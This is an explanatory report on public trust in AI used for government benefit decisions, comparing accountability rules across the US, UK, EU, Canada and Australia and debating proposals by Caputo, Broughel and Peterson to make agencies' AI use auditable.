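*What governs attitudes towards AI* analysed a survey of 3,524 American adults and found that individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology all helped to explain their views on AI. Distrust of politicians may explain part of the support for AI, but a government shouldn't assume that everyone who supports it is protesting against politicians, or that everyone who opposes it is satisfied with them.

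### A promise of better service, and then the risks

In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries to choose between a human and an algorithm in ten situations, most of them involving serious risks. A strong majority in every country preferred the human. Telling people briefly about the human's expertise raised that majority by only three percentage points.

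Survey experiments can show what changes people's minds by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same service and comparing their answers. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, did this with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Some descriptions had humans doing the work, and others had AI doing it with clear advantages. A third set described the same advantages but also warned that government would come to depend on AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could easily see how it reached them.

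| What people read | Trust in government, average score | Feeling of losing control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| The same, with a warning about dependence | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| The same, with a warning about challenging decisions | Below 3.21 | 5.36 |
| The same, with a warning about opacity | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |

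To compare such changes across different questions, researchers often calculate

standardised effect = difference between two averages / standard deviation

The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average, was about 1.4 points. The promise of benefits raised trust by 0.36 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but also increased the feeling of losing control by 0.25. The warnings increased that feeling by 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations, which is large for a single paragraph of text. After reading a warning, 66% to 71% of people wanted the state to use less AI.

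Wuttke and colleagues fear a "failure by success", in which people are won over by AI's early gains and discover its drawbacks only after government has come to rely on it. Their results fit that worry but don't show it happening, because nobody lived with such a system for years. The comparison was also uneven. No group read about a human service that had become faster, so the gain in trust may reflect the promise of better service more than the AI. No group read a warning about human offices either, though these can also be slow to explain their decisions and hard to challenge.

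### Whether a human or an appeal restores trust

People object less to AI that helps a human than to AI that decides alone. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, describes a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich in which participants considered decisions more legitimate when AI supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them. They consistently regarded fully autonomous decisions as illegitimate. A ministry can therefore gain acceptance by keeping a caseworker in the process without making its decisions any better, because the caseworker may still miss the software's errors, as the experiments with officials showed.

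Promising an appeal to a human helped less. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan told a random half of their British participants that anyone the AI wrongly refused could appeal to a civil servant. They mostly believed this, but were not statistically significantly more willing than the others to let AI decide. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, the information did slightly increase trust.

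This may seem to conflict with the strong reaction to Wuttke and colleagues' warning about challenging decisions. Perhaps people already assume they can appeal, so promising them an appeal adds little, while the lack of one alarms them. The two studies also measured different things, as one asked who should decide and the other asked how much control people felt they had.

Explanations may matter less to the public than experts expect. In choice experiments on algorithms for policing and health care, more than 3,000 Germans were willing to give up transparency for small gains in effectiveness. This finding is compatible with the argument that good results can't make an opaque decision legitimate, because that argument is about what people are owed, whether or not they ask for it.

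### Benefit claimants and everyone else

Dong and colleagues ran three studies with 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to find out whether benefit claimants see AI differently from other citizens. In the first, 987 Americans compared civil servants, who took eight weeks to decide a claim, with AI systems that were one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected more people. They marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely the civil servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, they accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. In the British study, which concerned the benefit Universal Credit, the figure was 5 points.

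At the American rate, a housing ministry with 10,000 eligible applicants could save each of them two weeks but wrongly refuse 480 more of them without making its system less popular. But participants read only that the AI made, for example, "5% more" false rejections. If civil servants wrongly reject 10% of applicants, that could mean an increase to 15% or to 10.5%. Participants who understood it the second way accepted far fewer extra wrongful refusals than the calculation suggests.

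Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on the scale in the United States and 5.7 in the United Kingdom. These differences are modest, and many claimants did accept AI. They are also easy to overlook, because claimants made up about a fifth of the American sample and their greater reluctance lowered the overall average by only 1.2 points. A ministry that surveys the whole population would need to interview extra claimants and report their answers separately to detect the difference.

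A government can't rely on other people to guess what claimants want. In the British study, participants earned a small bonus for each accurate prediction of the other group's answers. Claimants' predictions were about right, but people who weren't claiming overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 4.2 points. They did no better if they knew a claimant or had received other benefits. Asking an LLM to answer as a claimant would be a poor substitute, because such simulations performed badly for smaller groups.

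In the third study, from December 2024, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as other people did, which is surprising because they may urgently need the money. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about things that others fail to recognise. The study varied only speed and accuracy, so it couldn't identify those things. One plausible example is the chance to explain a complicated situation to somebody.

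Views also differ by work, age and race. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a 2020 survey covering 142 countries, in which 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers. Executives are more likely to choose such systems than to depend on them for decisions about their own benefits. In IE University's survey, over 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 favoured the algorithm in parliament, while most of those over 55 opposed it.

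Whether people prefer officials or AI can also depend on race. In another choice experiment, people preferred officials from racial minorities to AI, and members of minorities did so most strongly. But members of minorities had no clear preference between AI and an official from another group. People who expect prejudice from an official may see less disadvantage in dealing with AI.

### Trust and good service

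Wuttke and colleagues' participants trusted the government more after reading about AI's benefits, although offices were processing tax returns no faster than before. This trust reflects perceived legitimacy rather than responsiveness, so a government could increase it through publicity without becoming more responsive.

Official reports can have the same effect. Dong and colleagues quote an Australian government report for 2019–2020, according to which the benefits agency processed 1.3 million unemployment claims in 55 days, which would normally have taken two and a half years. That speed mattered to people who had just lost their jobs, but the figure doesn't show how many decisions were right. In the same financial year, the government conceded that a debt raised under its Robodebt scheme was unlawful.

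People can also reject a system that would serve them well. When British participants compared civil servants with AI that was equally fast and accurate, they leaned slightly towards the civil servants, with an average of 45.4 out of 100. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*, Yotam Margalit's research on AI in policy implementation found that people's views were neither fixed nor divided along party lines, and that learning about risks such as racial bias reduced support.

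Distrust can itself make a government less responsive. Dong and colleagues warn that people who need benefits may not apply if they fear that software will wrongly accuse them of fraud. A tenant who doesn't apply for that reason won't appear in the ministry's error rate, appeals or customer satisfaction surveys. To find out how trust relates to service, the ministry could ask 500 claimants whether it had treated them fairly, have experienced staff recheck the decisions on their claims, and interview eligible tenants who never applied.

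## Records of the rules meant to keep AI-shaped decisions accountable

A tenant who fears that software will wrongly accuse her of fraud can't inspect it herself. She depends on rules that make the ministry disclose the software, test it and correct its mistakes. These rules differ in what they cover and in which parts of accountability, as Bovens defined it, they provide: an explanation, a chance to ask questions, a judgment or a consequence. The table applies them to two cases from the housing ministry. In one, a risk score leads a caseworker to stop a family's payment. In the other, an LLM summary of 20,000 consultation replies shapes the formula for every family.

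| Rule | What people can find out | What they can do | Risk score | Summary of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Which AI an agency uses | Appeal, if the agency has set up a process | Covered if it is a "principal basis" for the decision | Usually no more than an entry on a list |
| UK transparency records | What a tool does | Nothing | Covered | Covered |
| UK law of 2025 | That software decided their case | Comment, ask for a human, contest the decision | Covered only without meaningful human involvement | Not covered |
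| EU AI Act | What part AI played in their case | Complain to a regulator | Covered from December 2027 | Not covered |
| Canada's directive | The system's likely impact and the reasons for a decision | Challenge the decision | Covered | Not covered |
| Australia's privacy law | Which kinds of decision involve software | Complain to a regulator | Covered from December 2026 | Not covered |

### What American agencies disclose

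In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which tells federal agencies to adopt AI faster and to control its riskier uses. Most agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. They have stricter duties for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. According to the consultancy ML Strategies, the definition includes decisions about civil rights, privacy, housing, credit and jobs. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) also lists access to critical government services.

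Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. Each agency judges its own compliance, and its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede the agency's work.

US federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 69%. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts it at 105% because it starts from a lower 2024 count. Some of the increase comes from fuller reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and a spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency had changed what it reported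 but had not made any major change in its use of AI. These counts exclude the military, which had 378 AI uses by February 2026 according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. They also exclude AI deployed through DOGE, according to Brookings.

The records of safeguards are much less complete than the list of AI systems. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information on managing risk. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally of OMB's data, shows the gaps for all 445 high-impact systems, including those not yet in use.

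| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Way to appeal | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

An agency that left an answer blank may still have done the work. But even among the 128 systems with an answer about appeals, only one in eight had a process in place.

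Some agencies filled gaps around the deadline, and the tally may not include their updates. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has almost half of the high-impact systems, completed the required fields for the 90 it was using and either retired four others or moved them back into development. The State Department had two high-impact systems and gave no appeals information for either. The departments of Justice, Transportation and Homeland Security were among those that had posted no update. Homeland Security was meanwhile using Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to photograph people and match them against a database.

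### How a system avoids the stricter duties

An agency can also avoid the duties by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. Under President Biden, similar duties applied to AI that controlled or "significantly influence[d]" an outcome. The Trump administration replaced this with the "principal basis" test. Of the uses Brookings could match between 2024 and 2025, 175 kept the stricter label and 32 lost it, including nine in Justice Department law enforcement. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 changes by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. They also decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although these belong to categories that OMB presumes are.

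Some of these decisions are easy to defend, such as the Energy Department's decision to remove the label from two general office assistants. But the test is hard to apply when software advises a person. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI plays any part in a decision.

The wording would clearly cover Robodebt, whose software calculated the debt itself, making its output a principal basis for the decision. It could miss the Dutch welfare scandal, where the model only selected claims and officials then examined them by hand. An agency could argue that the examination was the basis for stopping a family's allowance, even though the family would not have come under suspicion without the model's score. Under the memorandum, AI can be high-impact even when a human oversees the decision, but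 a footnote states that AI can be part of such a decision without being a principal basis for it.

AI used to write general policy is even easier to leave out of the high-impact category. A rule on gas pipelines affects people's safety, so an LLM's draft of it might qualify as high-impact on a plain reading of the memorandum. But the Transportation Department, which planned to draft rules with Gemini, can answer that its lawyers' judgment was the basis for the rule. The department isn't among the twelve agencies that account for 443 of the 445 high-impact uses in AI Analytics's tally.

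An ordinary chatbot may not get its own entry. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies need only certify once a year that they use common commercial AI products, unless a particular use is high-impact. The certification shows that an agency has the chatbot, but not whether an official used it to tidy up an email or to summarise the public's objections to a rule. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

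### What other countries' laws cover

British government policy requires central departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that deals with the public directly. The requirement covers general policy as well as individual cases, so the science ministry published a record for Consult, the tool that sorts consultation replies. But a record only explains the tool. It gives nobody a right to question the department or have a decision changed. Departments were also slow to comply, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025.

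The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives people stronger rights but covers fewer cases. Earlier British law generally prohibited significant decisions about a person by software alone, with some exceptions. Since February 2026 the new act has allowed most of them, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and have a human intervene. These rights don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved from the start. If a caseworker glances at a tenant's score and clicks "approve", the tenant's rights depend on whether that counts as meaningful involvement. Experiments on human review suggest that such a glance may not catch many errors.

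In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) argues that public-sector AI in Britain currently receives no meaningful scrutiny. He doesn't want individuals to have to recognise and challenge unlawful systems. This is a good objection to relying on personal rights, because a tenant who receives €40 too little may never suspect a software error. He proposes regular audits, compulsory incident reporting, approvals that expire, and an independent authority with enforcement powers.

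The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them. It also requires public bodies to assess such a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The act lists deciding who qualifies for public benefits as a high-risk use. But in July 2026 an amending law postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably do little for tenants before then.

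Tenants have some protection in the meantime. EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about decisions made by software alone. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The law might therefore also apply to a benefit office that nearly always follows its risk score, even if a caseworker formally makes the final decision.

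The AI Act's high-risk list doesn't include summarising consultation replies or drafting rules. A separate article requires a label on AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A ministry could therefore publish an LLM's justification for a housing formula without a label if it took editorial responsibility and a fifteen-minute check by its lawyer counted as a review.

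Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making dates from 2019 and covers systems that make an administrative decision about a client or a related assessment. This includes a risk score even if a caseworker makes the decision. The department must publish an impact assessment that places the system on one of four levels, and a human must make the final decision at the two highest. The department must also give clients reasons for the decision and tell them how to challenge it. But a formula that applies to every tenant is not a decision about a client, so an LLM could help write it without any impact assessment.

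Australia's reforms after Robodebt are incomplete. The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, with plain-language information for the public and algorithms open to expert scrutiny. The government began consulting on such a framework in November 2024. In October 2024, it had replaced the tribunal whose repeated rulings against income averaging had failed to stop the practice. The new tribunal's president is supposed to inform ministers of systemic problems that appear in its cases. This addresses a failure of Robodebt, although ministers could still ignore the warnings.

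From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy policies must also disclose the use of software in decisions that significantly affect people, including software that does much of the work for a human decision-maker. A woman billed for a debt she doesn't owe would learn from the policy that the department uses software, but not how the debt was calculated.

Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, examined 135 countries and found that fewer than one in five require their governments to disclose their own algorithmic systems. Where a country had an active AI framework, they found evidence that it was being implemented in only 55% of cases. The data end in September 2025 and may miss later progress.

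### Why general policy is left to older law

Most of these rules concern decisions about particular people, because those people have a reason to complain and a court can examine the file. The drafters could also assume that older law controls general policy. English courts already require officials to consider consultation replies conscientiously, and American courts can overturn a rule that lacks good reasons. Those duties apply no matter how much of the work an official gives to an LLM.

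The rules don't require a ministry to disclose that it used AI software, or to keep a list of the replies the software left out. The British records disclose the use of the software but don't identify the replies it left out.

### Caputo's three devices

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Nicholas Caputo, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, would require more evidence of this kind in the United States, including for general rules, and he expects AI to make that evidence easier to use. He starts from what he calls the capability-accountability trap. Governments need experts to deal with complicated technology, but judges, legislators and citizens can't follow the experts' reasoning, so they demand more procedure instead. An American agency recently needed three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation to change one number in an air pollution standard.

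In Caputo's view, the Supreme Court has tried to restore accountability by moving power from expert agencies to judges, Congress and the president, whose responsibility is easier to see. He thinks this makes government less capable. AI might avoid this trade-off by making complicated decisions easier to understand. A legislator's assistant could ask an AI system which assumptions a cost estimate depends on and learn, for example, that a new housing formula saves money only if rents rise by less than 3% a year. A tenant could ask why the ministry refused her claim and what evidence would help an appeal. Caputo admits that none of this helps if legislators don't want to oversee an agency.

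One of the three legal devices Caputo proposes is a "Model and System Dossier", which an agency would have to add to the official record when it relies on a new AI system to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would describe the system's purpose, data, test results, known failures and later changes. It would also name the officials responsible and record whether human reviewers actually use their discretion. Agencies would write more for a system that refuses benefits than for one that sorts mail. Much of this resembles what OMB already asks for, but Caputo wants it in administrative law so that people could challenge a decision in court over a gap in the dossier. Because the duty would cover rulemaking, it would also apply to AI that most existing laws leave out.

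A "material-model-change trigger" would cover software updates. Suppose the housing ministry updates its software and the overall share of approved claims stays at 70%, but the rate rises from 70% to 72.5% among 8,000 city tenants and falls from 70% to 60% among 2,000 rural tenants. City tenants gain 200 approvals and rural tenants lose 200, which a check of the overall rate would miss. Caputo would have agencies check the overall outcome, the effects on different groups, the factors behind the results and the system's basic design. After a material change, the agency would have to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its expected effects. If the update in effect changed the rule the software applies, the agency would have to follow the usual procedure for amending a rule.

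Under Caputo's last device, "deference to audit", judges would presume that the technical part of a decision was reasonable if the agency had tested and monitored the system and an independent auditor had confirmed that it met set standards. A tenant could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias that the auditors had overlooked. The agency would have a good reason to pay for testing, and judges wouldn't need to understand machine learning. If a court found a flaw, it could order the agency to repair the system without cancelling every decision. He points out that cancelling them all might leave millions of people without a settled decision, including many whom the flaw never affected.

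The plan depends on auditors who can get answers. Caputo suggests GAO as one of them, alongside agencies' own units and a central reviewer for the most important systems. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026) describes an 18-month audit in which four agencies gave GAO incomplete information and two more, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, didn't engage. That audit concerned data protection rather than AI models, but an agency could obstruct an AI audit in the same way. Under Caputo's plan, an agency that did so would at least lose the court's presumption that its system was reasonable.

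Auditors also need agreed standards. In March 2026, GAO found that OMB's guidance didn't clearly explain how to evaluate and audit AI systems that process sensitive information (Collins, 2026, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*). Until those standards exist, an agency could pass an easy audit and still receive the court's deference.

### Broughel's objection

In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) doubts that better tools will change how agencies behave. He is replying to a shorter essay in which Caputo made a similar case, and he objects that Caputo explains how AI could help agencies produce more, but not why officials would want different results. Officials often make decisions elsewhere and then present formal reasons for them, and AI could help them produce more impressive reasons for the same decisions.

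Suppose the housing minister wants to cut the benefit to save money. Her ministry's well-tested model correctly predicts that 3,000 families will fall behind on their rent. She makes the cut anyway and has an LLM write a 300-page dossier justifying it in terms of incentives to work. The dossier would be accurate and would satisfy the auditors, but the published reasons would not be her real reasons for the cut.

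Broughel also expects AI to make public comments less informative to agencies. GAO surveyed 52 offices that write rules, and almost all reported that public comments had led to at least some substantive change. A detailed comment used to take expertise and money, which suggested that its sender had something at stake and something worth saying. Once anyone can generate one, agencies may take all comments less seriously, and people with real knowledge may stop writing them. Broughel compares this with the economist George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which buyers who can't recognise a good car offer less for every car, so owners of good ones stop selling. The comparison is weaker where officials can check a comment's content.

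In a note published with the reply, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary, but he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people, might create those incentives. Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agencies' decisions directly, which would make it riskier for agencies to give a bad justification. He regards the outcome as an open question.

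The American inventory supports part of each argument. OMB publishes its data in machine-readable form, so an outside group could count the blank entries for appeals, which is the kind of easy analysis Caputo hopes for. But the count didn't get the entries filled in, and a tenant needs somebody with the power to make the agency do so. Caputo's article would give courts that power, so it does more to answer Broughel's objection than Caputo's hopes for AGI do. It would still not cover a lawful but harmful choice like the minister's, which voters and parliament have to judge.

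### When the next government learns the rules

Detailed and predictable checks could also help a government that wants to abuse its power. Peterson (2026) models this risk formally in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*. Laws leave many cases open to dispute, so an agency that uses AI has to turn them into practical checks that either pass an action or flag it. To defend these checks in court, the agency needs them to give stable results, but that stability also lets insiders learn which actions will pass and which will be flagged.

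In the model, one government sets the safeguards, agencies then adopt AI under pressure to modernise, and a new government inherits the result. The new government is autocratic with probability δ and otherwise democratic. An autocratic one weighs what it can gain from abuse against the risk that somebody detects or reverses it. Better records deter open violations at first. After that, further standardisation can increase the danger, because a hostile government can learn from it which actions will pass.

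An invented example shows how a software check can differ from a human bureaucracy. A new minister wants to stop payments to 50 tenants' leaders who criticised her. If 50 caseworkers each have an independent 20% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them comply is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. If software checks the justification instead, and each new wording has an independent 5% chance of passing, an aide who tries 60 wordings has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding one that works. The aide can then use that wording for all 50 people.

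The example gives human officials too much credit. A minister can choose obedient caseworkers, and refusals are rarely independent because people look to their colleagues before taking a risk. Robodebt ran for years even though some of its staff objected. Peterson offers a theory but no data on how often governments exploit such checks, and does not recommend abandoning audits or standard procedures.

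A new government may also find it easier to rewrite a rule than to study it. The Trump administration openly replaced the Biden administration's test for high-risk AI with a narrower one. It could do this by memorandum because the test wasn't in a statute. Peterson's warning matters more where parliament or the courts would resist such a change and a government therefore has to appear to obey the existing rules.

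Caputo wants dossiers to follow a consistent format across government so that auditors can compare systems. That consistency could also let a hostile minister reuse a trick that worked in one department in another. A ministry could reduce this risk by recording every failed attempt to pass a check and automatically sending the record to an auditor the minister doesn't control. In the example, the auditor would see the 59 rejected justifications for stopping the same payments that came before the one that passed.
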